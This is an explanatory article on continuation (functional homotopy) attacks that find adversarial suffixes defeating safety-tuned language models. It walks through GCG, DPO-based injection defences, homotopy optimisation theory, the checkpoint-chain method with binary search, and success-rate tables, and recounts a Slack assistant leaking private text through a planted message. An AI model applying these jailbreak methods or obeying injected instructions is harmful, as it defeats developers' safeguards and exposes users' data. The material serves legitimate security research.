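# Continuation attacks on safety-tuned language models and what they show about the loss landscape

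## Safety-tuned models, adversarial suffixes and two kinds of loss landscape

A continuation attack is a way of finding inputs that defeat a language model's safety training. The attacker finds an input that works against a weakened version of the model, then adjusts it little by little while moving back towards the hardened model, the final version after safety training. On several open models this has worked where a direct search on the hardened model nearly always failed. That makes the method useful to security engineers, and it also gives evidence about what safety training changes in a network and what it leaves in place.

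### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The symbol θ stands for all of them together. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

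P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers use the negative natural logarithm instead. A continuation with probability 1 scores 0, and one with probability 0.001 scores about 6.9.

Turning these probabilities into text requires a rule. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) distinguishes deterministic rules from random ones. Greedy decoding, the simplest deterministic rule, repeatedly adds the most probable token to the text. With the same weights and prompt, it always gives the same answer. But a very small change in the probabilities can produce a completely different response if it swaps the top two candidates for an early token.

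### Safety fine-tuning

Developers usually train language models in stages, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token in a large mass of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows, in which people compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or ignore injected instructions.

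In its supervised form, the training data pair a prompt x with a desired response y⁺, such as a refusal, and the loss is simply −log P(y⁺ | x) under the current weights. Preference optimisation adds an undesired response y⁻ to each example. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

ℓ(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log Pθ(y⁺ | x)/Pref(y⁺ | x) − log Pθ(y⁻ | x)/Pref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a scaling constant, and Pref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss falls when the desired response becomes more likely relative to the undesired one. The frozen copy limits how far the model drifts.

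Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that the undesired response matters a great deal. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L possible responses of length L, so raising the probability of one reveals little about the probability of any particular other. They compared their DPO-based defence, also called SecAlign, with StruQ, an earlier supervised defence, on Llama-7B. StruQ reduced the average log probability of the undesired response to only about −140, while SecAlign reduced it to as low as −300 without lowering the probability of the desired response.

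Many developers do not retrain the whole network for this. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. The corrected layer uses W₀ + BA. For a d_out × d_in matrix, a correction of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers instead of d_in · d_out (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. After training, the developer can add the correction to the frozen matrix, and the model runs as fast as before. Chen and colleagues trained fewer than 0.5% of the weights this way. A model hardened with this method therefore differs from its predecessor only by low-rank corrections to some of its layers.

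A small change in weights can still make a large change in behaviour, and measuring the behaviour needs a different tool. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v)/Q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more weight on tokens that are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so it is not a true distance.

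Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety fine-tuning has its effect. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, fed each answer token by token to a safety-tuned model and its untuned base, and computed the divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. For both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with this, forcing the untuned Llama-2-7B to open with a stock refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-tuned models, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

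*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for this shallowness based on the training gradient. A base model that has begun a refusal already tends to continue it, so the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and both supervised training and DPO mainly change the opening. Other methods affect more of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an explicit assessment before it answers, and its divergence from the untrained model spreads over that assessment and fades after the decision. Shallowness thus seems to be a feature of the common methods, including StruQ and SecAlign, which are built on the same two losses, and probably not of safety fine-tuning in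 general.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attackers have two goals, and the continuation experiments cover both. In a jailbreak, the person typing the prompt tries to word a request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. NIST classes this as a kind of direct prompting attack. In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, but a document, web page or e-mail that the model has to process contains hostile text. The attack succeeds if the model follows that text as an instruction. NIST calls this variety indirect prompt injection and traces it to the design fault of sending data and instructions to the model through the same channel.

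Chen and colleagues describe a demonstration against the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. An attacker planted a message in a public channel. When a user later asked the assistant about something confidential, it also retrieved the planted message, followed its instructions, and offered a link that would send the private text to the attacker.

It is also easier to tell whether an injection worked than whether a jailbreak did. In their main injection tests, both Chen and colleagues and *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) inject an instruction to print one fixed, harmless word, and count the attack as a success if the response begins with that word. Jailbreaks have no test this clear. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual substitutes: looking for a target phrase, asking another model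 to judge the response, training a classifier, or having people label the responses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases that pass the chosen test. An injection ASR can usually be taken at face value, but jailbreak ASRs from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same test.

### The attack loss and the search for a suffix

The attacks in question work by adding an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish, to the end of a prompt or an injected instruction. Let p be the prompt, s the suffix and y* the response that the attacker wants. The attack loss is

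F(θ, s) = −log Pθ(y* | p‖s)

where p‖s means the prompt followed by the suffix. A low value is good for the attacker. This is the loss that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced for jailbreaks. Their target was not the harmful content itself, since a request has many possible answers, but an opening phrase that agrees to help. A model that has started that way usually goes on. In the light of the measurements by Qi and colleagues the choice makes sense, because the opening tokens are where safety fine-tuning has changed the model most. It does leave a gap between low loss and real success, as a model can agree in its first sentence and decline in its second.

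For a given model, the success set is the set of all suffixes whose attack loss lies at or below some threshold a:

S(θ) = { s : F(θ, s) ≤ a }

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for its own continuation method. A natural reference point for the threshold is log 2, about 0.69. If F is below log 2, the whole target has a probability above one half. Every token in it must then do so too, and greedy decoding is certain to produce the target. Suffixes with a somewhat higher loss may still succeed, but they are not guaranteed to.

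Finding a suffix in the success set is hard because there are so many candidates, about 10⁹⁰ for suffixes of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if nothing is assumed about the network, so a fast method that works on every model is unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model may be much easier to attack.

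The standard search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), also from Zou and colleagues. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss, draws a batch of the promising ones, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best. On Vicuna, an open chat model, it produced the exact target string in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, the method it builds on. The gradient is the weak part of GCG because it describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. Wang and colleagues found that using the gradient to choose replacement tokens was only marginally better than choosing them at random. GCG also depends heavily on its starting string, which is normally a row of identical punctuation marks.

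Robey and colleagues randomly altered suffixes that GCG had found for Vicuna and Llama 2. For some kinds of alteration, changing 10% of the characters was enough to bring the ASR below 1%. Successful suffixes therefore look isolated, with nearly all the strings around them failing. But altering one character can break a token into several, so changing 10% of the characters may change well over 10% of the tokens. Random changes would also almost always miss a narrow chain of working suffixes, so such a chain could still connect two distant strings.

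### One function, two landscapes

The attack loss depends on both the weights θ and the suffix s, and researchers use the phrase "loss landscape" for how the loss varies with either. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a study of image classifiers, uses separate names for the two landscapes. The weight loss landscape shows how the loss changes with the weights, which the developer adjusts during training while holding a collection of prompts and responses fixed. The input loss landscape shows how the loss changes with the input. An attacker searches this second landscape by changing s while holding θ fixed.

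For language models, the loss landscape over weights is very different from the one over suffixes. Weights are continuous, so a developer can make a change small enough that the loss should change only slightly, which is why gradient descent works so well. Because suffixes are discrete, the smallest possible change is to replace one token, and this may make the loss jump. The difference is smaller for image classifiers, since an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount.

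Each setting of the weights has its own input landscape, and a training step changes that whole landscape. A continuation attack uses this by changing the weights in small steps, from weakened to hardened, and adjusting the suffix after each step so that it still works. This is the general principle of homotopy methods, which follow the solution of an easy problem as the problem gradually becomes a hard one. Weight space and input space are commonly confused. Studies of safety basins, the regions of weight space in which a model stays safe, vary the weights, so a wide basin does not by itself imply that adversarial suffixes are rare.

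The developer and the attacker want opposite things from the same probabilities. If the attacker's target y* is the undesired response y⁻ in the DPO loss, then a lower loss for the developer generally means a higher one for the attacker. Yang and colleagues put this as an approximation. Suppose that one step of fine-tuning with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ′. In terms of the attack loss, their formula becomes

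F(θ′, s) ≈ F(θ, s) − η · ∇F(θ, s) · ∇ℓ(θ)

with both gradients taken over the weights. When the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the attack loss rises. A low point for the developer in the weight landscape can then be high ground for the attacker in the input landscape.

Yang and colleagues offer this as a heuristic about individual suffixes, and it does not imply that the loss rises for every suffix. SecAlign's training examples contain only simple, hand-designed injections, because running GCG inside the training loop would have taken too much computation. For strings unlike those examples, the effect depends on how well the training generalises.

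Chen and colleagues tracked GCG's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It dropped quickly to almost zero against the undefended model and against StruQ. Against SecAlign, it ended higher than it had started against StruQ. This suggests that the training generalised well, but it doesn't establish that the success set was now empty or close to it.

Yang and colleagues then attacked their own replication of that defence on 50 prompts. GCG applied directly to the hardened model succeeded on 6% of them, and on 12% when allowed as many steps as the continuation attack. The continuation attack, which passed through saved checkpoints of the defence's training, succeeded on 88%. All three figures are for the same final weights. A failed search cannot rule out a working suffix, and here working suffixes existed for at least 44 of the 50 prompts. The fine-tuning had made them hard to find from the usual starting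 point. It remains unclear whether safety fine-tuning removes most of the inputs that defeat a model, moves them, or only blocks the ordinary routes by which a search would reach them.

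## How a continuation method follows an easy solution to a hard one

Continuation attacks use a procedure that mathematicians developed, long before language models, to solve equations and minimise functions when they had no good starting point.

### The homotopy and the loop

A homotopy is a function H(x, t) that turns an easy problem into a hard one as the number t goes from 0 to 1. H(x, 0) is the easy problem, H(x, 1) is the hard one, and the function changes continuously in between. For an easy function f₀ and a hard function f₁, the simplest homotopy is a weighted average:

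H(x, t) = (1 − t) · f₀(x) + t · f₁(x)

The method first finds an x that minimises H(x, 0). It then increases t slightly and runs a local search on the new function, starting from the old x (a warm start). If the function has changed only a little, the old x should be almost right and need only a small correction. The method keeps increasing t and searching again until t = 1.

In a continuation attack, x is the suffix s and the homotopy is

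H(s, t) = F(θ(t), s)

where θ(t) is a path through weight space from the weakened model at t = 0 to the hardened model at t = 1. This is different from averaging the losses of the two models, because the attack loss is not linear in the weights. The loss on an intermediate model may lie well above or below both ends. The attacker also doesn't need the best suffix at each stage, only one whose loss is below the threshold for success.

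The easy problem must have a known solution, and there is a simple way to build one around any starting point. *Continuation methods for higher-order topology optimization* (2026), which concerns the layout of material in engineered structures, describes it for an equation g(x) = 0. Choose any point x₀ and set

H(x, t) = g(x) − (1 − t) · g(x₀)

At t = 0, any x₀ solves H = 0. As t grows, the subtracted amount shrinks to zero and the original equation returns. Similarly, the functional homotopy method of Wang and colleagues retrains a language model's weights until an arbitrary starting string already succeeds.

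### Earlier uses

In the introduction to *Numerical Continuation Methods* (1990), Allgower and Georg trace the use of continuous deformations in mathematics back to Poincaré and Klein in the 1880s. They date their first use for solving systems of nonlinear equations to 1934 at the latest, in the work of Lahaye.

Interior-point methods apply the idea to problems with constraints. They add a penalty that grows without limit near the edge of the permitted region, then gradually weaken it. Suppose the task is to find the smallest x that is at least 1. The method minimises x − μ · log(x − 1), which is lowest at x = 1 + μ. Lowering μ from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 moves the solution from 2 to 1.1 to 1.01, smoothly approaching the correct answer of 1. Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recounts that researchers used these barrier methods widely in the 1960s but had almost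 abandoned them by the early 1980s. Researchers took them up again after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast interior method for linear programming. A year later, researchers established a formal link between his method and the earlier barrier methods.

Gaussian continuation makes a function easier to minimise by blurring it. At each point it replaces the function's value with an average of the surrounding values, weighted by a bell curve of width σ. A wide curve smooths away the small dips where a local search would get stuck. The method minimises the blurred function, narrows the curve, and repeats until σ = 0. For example, sin(x) + sin(20x) is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. Blurring with σ = 0.2 multiplies the ripple by e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, and the slow wave by 0.98. A search on the blurred function can follow the slow wave down to its trough before the ripples return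 as σ shrinks.

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, give a limit on how bad the final answer can be:

f(x̂) ≤ w₁ · f† + w₂ · √α

Here x̂ is the point where the method ends, f† is the minimum of the simplified function, and α measures how much fine structure f has. The constants w₁ and w₂ do not depend on f. The bound is useful because, for some functions, one can calculate it without running the method. It doesn't guarantee that the method finds the global minimum, and it assumes there is a continuous path of solutions to follow.

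### When there is a smooth path, and how it breaks

For continuous x, the implicit function theorem gives a condition for such a path. At a minimum of H the gradient ∇H with respect to x is zero. The Hessian, written ∇²H, is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the function curves around that point. If H is smooth enough and the Hessian is non-singular, meaning that it has an inverse, then exactly one curve of solutions x(t) passes through the point, at least for small changes in t. Differentiating ∇H = 0 along this curve gives its speed:

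dx/dt = −(∇²H)⁻¹ · ∂(∇H)/∂t

The solution moves faster as t changes when the valley around it is flatter. The formula does not apply where the Hessian is singular.

Keller (1986), in *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems*, turns this into a limit on the step size for a general equation G(u, λ) = 0, with λ in the role of t. For minimisation, G is the gradient. Let M be the size of the inverse of the derivative of G with respect to u. Let A bound how fast G changes with λ, B how fast that derivative changes with u, and C how fast it changes with λ. The equation then certainly still has a solution near the old one after a step of up to

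1 / (4M²AB + 2MC)

Doubling M cuts the safe step to between a quarter and a half of its previous size. As the derivative approaches singularity, M grows without limit and the safe step shrinks to zero. Keller notes that, in practice, the first sign of trouble is that the method needs smaller and smaller steps.

Keller's population models show what can happen at such a point. One of them leads to the equation −u² + 2u + λ = 0 when one of its two parameters is fixed at 2. The solutions are u = 1 ± √(1 + λ). As λ falls from 0 to −0.75, they move from 0 and 2 to 0.5 and 1.5. At λ = −1 they meet at u = 1, and below that there are no real solutions, so a method tracking the upper solution has nothing left to follow. This is a fold, and in a one-dimensional minimisation problem it means that a minimum has met a maximum and both have disappeared.

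Solutions can also split. The equation −u³ + λu = 0 has one real solution, u = 0, when λ is negative, and two more, u = ±√λ, when λ is positive. If the equation describes the slope of a valley, the valley splits into two as λ becomes positive, with a ridge between them at u = 0. A search that sits exactly at zero is then on the ridge, and even a tiny disturbance determines which valley it ends up in.

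A program can get past a simple fold by measuring progress along the curve instead of in λ, so that λ can decrease for a while. This does not help if the curve never reaches the hard problem. *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization* (Dunlavy and O'Leary, 2005) describes a method that runs a local search at each value of λ and accepts the result even if it is not on the old path. If the path ends, the search can move to another one. This suits an attacker, who does not need any particular suffix and can switch to a different one at any stage. However, the method is only guaranteed to end at a local minimum of the hard problem.

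### How much the intermediate problems help

Dunlavy and O'Leary also prove a result that helps to explain when intermediate problems are worth the trouble. The basin of attraction of a solution is the set of starting points from which a local search arrives at it. Suppose that the method tries one random new point at each stage, in addition to the warm start. Let Vⱼ be the share of the search space that lies in the basin of the best solution at stage j. Stages count from the point where the path leading to the final answer first becomes the best one. If the steps are small enough that a search inside this basin stays inside it, and the search was not already there, the chance of success over m stages is

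1 − (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂) … (1 − Vₘ)

Suppose the basin fills 10% of the space in the hard problem. Four random attempts on the hard problem alone have a 34% chance of success. If the basin instead fills 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the space over four stages, one random attempt at each stage gives a 70% chance. But if the basin is no larger in the easier problems, random search on the hard problem does as well. A continuation attack therefore has an advantage only if weakening the model enlarges the region from which a search reaches a suffix that also works on the hardened model.

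In their experiments, plain continuation did less well than one might expect. An ordinary local search solved 30 of 35 standard test problems from the usual starting points. Continuation found the best solution to only one of the remaining five, although they tried every number of steps from 1 to 100. One of the failures was on a function with a high barrier between the starting point and the best solution. When they added small random perturbations and kept several candidates at each stage, continuation solved that problem in all ten runs with nine steps.

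Another test used a function of 100 variables with many local minima. A single local search from a random point succeeded in 20% of runs and used 35 function evaluations on average. Continuation with four steps succeeded in 43% but used 119 evaluations. Three independent random starts would use about 105 evaluations and succeed about 49% of the time, so on this function continuation did no better than repeating the local search with a similar amount of computation. With eight steps, the success rate fell to 36%. The version with perturbations reached 94% at four steps but used 695 evaluations, enough for 19 random starts.

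Comparisons between continuation attacks and direct search also need to account for differences in computation. Yang and colleagues did this in their comparison, and the remaining gap was far too large for computation to explain.

The choice of easy problem matters too, and one that resembles the hard problem can be a bad choice. Dunlavy and O'Leary minimised sin(x) + sin(Nx) starting from either −sin(x) + sin(Nx), which has the same ripples, or a parabola. The two did about equally well for small N, but the parabola was clearly better for larger N because the rippled function's lowest point was far from the hard problem's, with many local minima in between. A weakened model that shares almost all its weights with the hardened one could be a poor starting point for the same reason, if the suffixes that work on it are far from those that work on the hardened model.

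### Strings of tokens have no smooth path

None of the theory about Hessians carries over directly to suffixes. Wang and colleagues define their homotopy as a continuous function, but they treat the set of token strings as a discrete space, on which every function is continuous. The definition therefore only requires continuity in t. For any fixed suffix, the attack loss does change continuously as the weights move.

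The lowest loss that any suffix of a given length can achieve also changes continuously, since it is the minimum of a finite number of continuous functions. But the suffix that achieves it stays the same until another overtakes it. At that point the two have equal losses but may share no tokens, so a local search that replaces one token at a time may be unable to get from one to the other without increasing the loss along the way.

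This is not a serious problem for an attacker, who can use any string in the success set. Wang and colleagues argue that two models one gradient update apart have very similar success sets, so a suffix that works on one is a good starting point for attacking the other. They do not say how similar the sets are, but one could measure this by finding how far the weights can move before a working suffix stops working.

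### The margin bound

Suppose that the attack loss of a suffix changes by at most K for each unit of distance in weight space. For any two sets of weights θ and θ′ in the region that the path crosses,

|F(θ′, s) − F(θ, s)| ≤ K · ‖θ′ − θ‖

where ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the distance between them. Let a be the threshold for success, and let the suffix have a margin m on the current model, so that F(θ, s) = a − m. Its loss on the new model is then at most

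F(θ′, s) ≤ a − m + K · ‖θ′ − θ‖

The right-hand side is no greater than a as long as

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ m / K

A suffix with margin m therefore still works after any step of up to m/K, in any direction. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.2 and K = 2, the margin is 0.3 and steps of up to 0.15 are safe. If the path from the weakened to the hardened model has length 3, and the attacker brings the loss back down to 0.2 after each step, 20 steps are enough. If the search can only restore a margin of 0.1, the safe step is 0.05 and the same path needs 60 steps. A suffix exactly at the threshold has no safe step. It can therefore help to keep searching for a while after a suffix starts to work, before moving on to the next model.

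The margin here plays the same role as the non-singular Hessian in the continuous case. As the margin shrinks, so does the largest step guaranteed to be safe. The bound also suggests why the spacing of saved checkpoints could matter to an attack that relies on them.

The bound does not guarantee that the attacker can restore the margin. For that, each intermediate model must have a suffix with a loss of 0.2 or less, and the search must be able to find it. K is also hard to know for a real network. A value that covers the worst direction in a space of billions of weights could be so large that the safe steps are too small to be useful, even though the loss hardly changes in the directions that training actually takes. A move longer than m/K may still succeed, since the loss may rise more slowly than in the worst case, or fall.

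The inequality works in both directions. If some suffix has margin m on the hardened model, it must also work on every model within m/K of the hardened one. Working suffixes therefore exist throughout the last part of the path, and an attack that fails there has been following the wrong suffix.

### Five strings in a row

A small example shows how an intermediate problem can determine whether a search succeeds. Five strings are arranged in a row, and the search starts at string 1. At each step, it moves to the neighbouring string with the lower loss, and it stops when no neighbour has a lower loss than the current string. It succeeds if it reaches a loss of 0.3 or less.

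| Problem | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 | String 4 | String 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A direct search on the hard problem starts at string 1, which has a loss of 0.6, and stops there because its only neighbour has a higher loss of 0.9. It never reaches string 5, which would have worked.

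On the easy problem, the search lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 and stops successfully at string 3. If it then goes straight to the hard problem, it gets stuck again, because string 3 has a loss of 0.7 there and the strings on either side have losses of 0.9 and 0.8.

On the middle problem, string 3 has a loss of 0.5, string 4 has 0.4 and string 5 has 0.3, so the search moves to string 5. When the hard problem replaces the middle one, the search starts from string 5, where its loss is already 0.2. The middle problem would not have been enough by itself, because a search that started on it from string 1 would face an increase in loss from 0.6 to 0.7.

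No string works on both the easy and the middle problem. String 3 had a margin of only 0.1 and its loss rose by 0.3, so the margin bound did not guarantee that it would still work, and it failed. The attack succeeded because the loss on the middle problem decreased along the way from the old solution to a new one. Continuation can therefore work even when the success sets do not overlap, provided that the local search can get from one to the next.

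If the hard loss of string 5 is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the lowest loss on the hard problem is 0.6, so the success set is empty and no method can succeed. The three-stage search still reaches string 5, but then moves back through string 4 and stops at string 3 with a loss of 0.7. The search that skipped the middle problem also stopped there, even though a working string was then two places away. An attacker who sees only the final string and its loss cannot tell whether the search missed a working string or none existed.

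Continuation can also miss a solution that a direct search would find. If string 5 keeps its 0.9 and the hard loss of string 1 drops to 0.2, a direct search succeeds without moving. The three-stage search still ends at string 3, because the easier problems lead it away from string 1, the only string that works.

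## Weakening a model by training, then returning to the original

A continuation attack needs a chain of models that leads from a weakened version to the hardened one. In functional homotopy, Wang and colleagues create this chain by training the hardened model to become less safe and saving its weights along the way. They then attack the saved models in reverse order, ending with the original model. An attacker needs the hardened model's weights, but no record of how its developers trained it.

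### Treating the weights as a variable

An ordinary attack never changes the weights. Wang and colleagues write its loss as fₚ(x), where x is the input and p stands for the weights, which serve only as a label for the model. They then write the same loss as F(p, x), with the weights as a second variable. This is the attack loss F(θ, s) in different notation. The attacker can now also lower the loss by holding the suffix fixed and looking for weights on which it works.

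Looking for weights is much easier, because they are continuous and gradient descent works well on them. The attacker starts from the hardened weights θ₀ and an arbitrary suffix s̄, and repeats the step

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η · ∇F(θᵢ, s̄)

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is over the weights. The descent stops at the first θₜ for which F(θₜ, s̄) ≤ a, the threshold for success. The attacker keeps all the weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θₜ. The starting suffix works on θₜ by construction, so the easiest problem in the chain comes with its solution. The numbering runs from hard to easy, and the homotopy follows it backwards from θₜ to θ₀.

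The argument that neighbouring models have similar success sets relies on their being one update apart, but updates vary in size. The distance between θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ is η · ‖∇F‖, so at a fixed learning rate η the saved models lie furthest apart where the gradient is steepest. For example, in a model with a single weight, where F(θ, s̄) = (3 − θ)², θ₀ = 0 and η = 0.25, the weight moves to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the loss falls from 9 to 2.25, 0.56 and 0.14. The first update covers half the distance to the minimum. On the way back this is the last step, and no saved model divides it into smaller ones. Real training need not follow this pattern, since the learning rate usually varies, but the example shows why the end of the return could be the hard part.

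The basic scheme weakens a model separately for each request, but Wang and colleagues weakened each model once for all their test requests together, so every attack on that model used the same chain. They also found that a model weakened by minimising the attack loss itself could learn to produce the agreeing phrase and little else, and a judge checking for actual help rejected the response. Training on separate material reduced this problem, but the models close to the original were then consistently harder to attack.

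### The way back

To return to the original model, the attacker starts each search on θᵢ from a suffix that works on θᵢ₊₁. The search picks a position in the suffix, tries random tokens there, computes the loss for each, keeps the best, and repeats. Ideally, each stage ends with F(θᵢ, sᵢ) ≤ a, and the suffix s₀ from the last stage is the result.

Searching on every saved model would take a long time, partly because the program has to load new weights at each stage. Wang and colleagues skip most of the models with a kind of binary search. With 500 saved models, the attacker first runs a search on model 250, beginning with the starting suffix. If that search succeeds, the attacker uses the new suffix to begin a search on model 125, and then continues through models 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and finally 0, the hardened model. If every search succeeds, the attacker needs nine searches instead of 500.

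If a search fails within its iteration limit, the attacker discards the resulting suffix and tries a weaker model, halfway back to the last success. For example, if the search succeeds at model 500 and fails at model 250, the attacker next tries model 375. If that succeeds, the attacker again moves halfway to the hardened model, to model 187, even though the search at model 250 failed. When no model is left between the current one and the last success, the attacker keeps the failed suffix and continues from it.

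The first jump in this procedure crosses half the chain, which is further than the argument about neighbouring models supports. But the jumps shrink from 250 updates to a single one as the attacker gets closer to the hardened model, so the smallest steps come where the models are likely to be hardest to attack.

### Why no fast method works on every network

To justify starting with a weakened model and working back to the original, Wang and colleagues prove that finding a successful input is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the network. They do this by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a small neural network.

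A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three entries each. An entry is a variable, which can be true or false, or the negation of a variable. A clause holds if at least one of its entries is true. For example,

(X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃)

has two clauses. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes all the clauses hold.

The network has one input xᵢ for each variable, equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, and it represents "not Xᵢ" by 1 − xᵢ. For each clause it adds up the three entries and caps the sum at 1, using the function

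r(z) = max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0)

which ordinary network units can compute. The result c is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The output of the network is minus the sum over all k clauses:

f(x) = −(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

The output reaches −k exactly when every clause holds. In the example, the input (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses and gives −2, while (1, 1, 0) fails the second clause and gives −1. So a method that could decide, for any network, whether some input brings the output down to a given threshold would also solve 3-SAT. No polynomial-time method can do that unless P = NP.

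The remaining step is to put this small network inside a language model. Its embedding, the layer that turns tokens into numbers, can map every token to 0 or 1, so that a suffix becomes an input x. The output layer can give the target token a score of −f(x) and every other token a constant score. The attack loss is then

log(1 + C · e^f(x))

for some positive constant C, and it is lowest where f(x) is lowest.

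This is a worst-case statement about arbitrary networks, and trained models can be far easier to attack. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, replacing tokens at random defeated Mistral 7B on 98.5% of requests within 500 iterations.

The theorem also applies to functional homotopy. If a formula has no solution, no input to the original network reaches the threshold. Gradient descent can still change the weights until some input does, but the attack must fail when it returns to the original weights. An attacker's ability to weaken a model is therefore no evidence that a working suffix exists for the original.

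### What token gradients are worth

The random search in functional homotopy leaves out the token gradient, which is the central idea of GCG. Wang and colleagues first show what GCG's choice would achieve if the loss were linear in the input. Each token corresponds to a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b changes one entry by −1 and another by +1, so a linear loss changes by

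g_b − g_a

where g is the gradient at that position in the suffix. The best replacement is then the token with the lowest gradient entry. For a change as large as a whole token, however, this linear estimate can be badly wrong.

Wang and colleagues measured how wrong the gradient's ranking of tokens was, using 20 requests and four random suffix positions for each. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary, ranked the tokens by their true loss, and compared this ranking with the gradient's using rank-biased overlap. This is a weighted average, over all values of d, of the share of tokens that two rankings have in common among their top d. Across the four models, the gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517, while a random ranking scored about 0.50. For image models, they cite typical scores above 0.90.

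This probably understates the gradient's value. On average, two random rankings of V tokens share only a fraction d/V of their top d, which is tiny when d is small. A random ranking can score 0.50 only if the weights are spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. GCG draws its candidates from the top few hundred of 32,000 or more tokens. Even if the gradient's top few hundred held many more good tokens than expected by chance, the score would hardly change.

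The attack results are also less clear-cut than the ranking test. A GCG iteration takes 85% longer than a random search iteration, so 500 GCG iterations take about as long as 900 random ones. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 iterations, while random search succeeded on 37.5% after 1,000. On Llama-3, with the same iteration counts, random search did slightly better than GCG, at 47.0% against 44.5%.

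Later evidence suggests that the gradient does help. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, with the same limit on computation for each. PAL, a variant of GCG, came first with an average rank of about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, had an average rank of about 5, and the difference between the two exceeds the 1.48 needed for statistical significance. GCG's average rank was 4.5, so a well-designed search without gradients can match it.

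### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues tested functional homotopy on four open models from 2023 and 2024, using 200 harmful requests, 100 from each of two public test collections. They compared it with GCG, with AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to refine handwritten jailbreak prompts, and with random search directly on the hardened model. Functional homotopy used the same random search at each stage. Another language model judged whether the responses gave real help. The table gives the ASR after 500 and 1,000 iterations, except for Mistral and Vicuna, where they stopped at 500 because nearly every attack had already succeeded.

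| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 53.5%, 61.5% | 17.0%, 19.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| GCG | 53.5%, 63.5% | 44.5%, 59.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random search | 28.0%, 37.5% | 33.5%, 47.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Functional homotopy | 86.5%, 99.5% | 46.0%, 76.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

The results for Mistral and Vicuna provide little evidence about continuation, because there was no room for improvement. On the two Llama models, the most informative comparison is with random search, which differs from functional homotopy only in that it doesn't use weakened models. Passing through the chain of weakened models raised the number of requests on which the attack succeeded from 75 to 199 on Llama-2, and from 94 to 153 on Llama-3. The advantage on Llama-3 appeared slowly. After 500 iterations, functional homotopy had succeeded on only three more requests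 than GCG.

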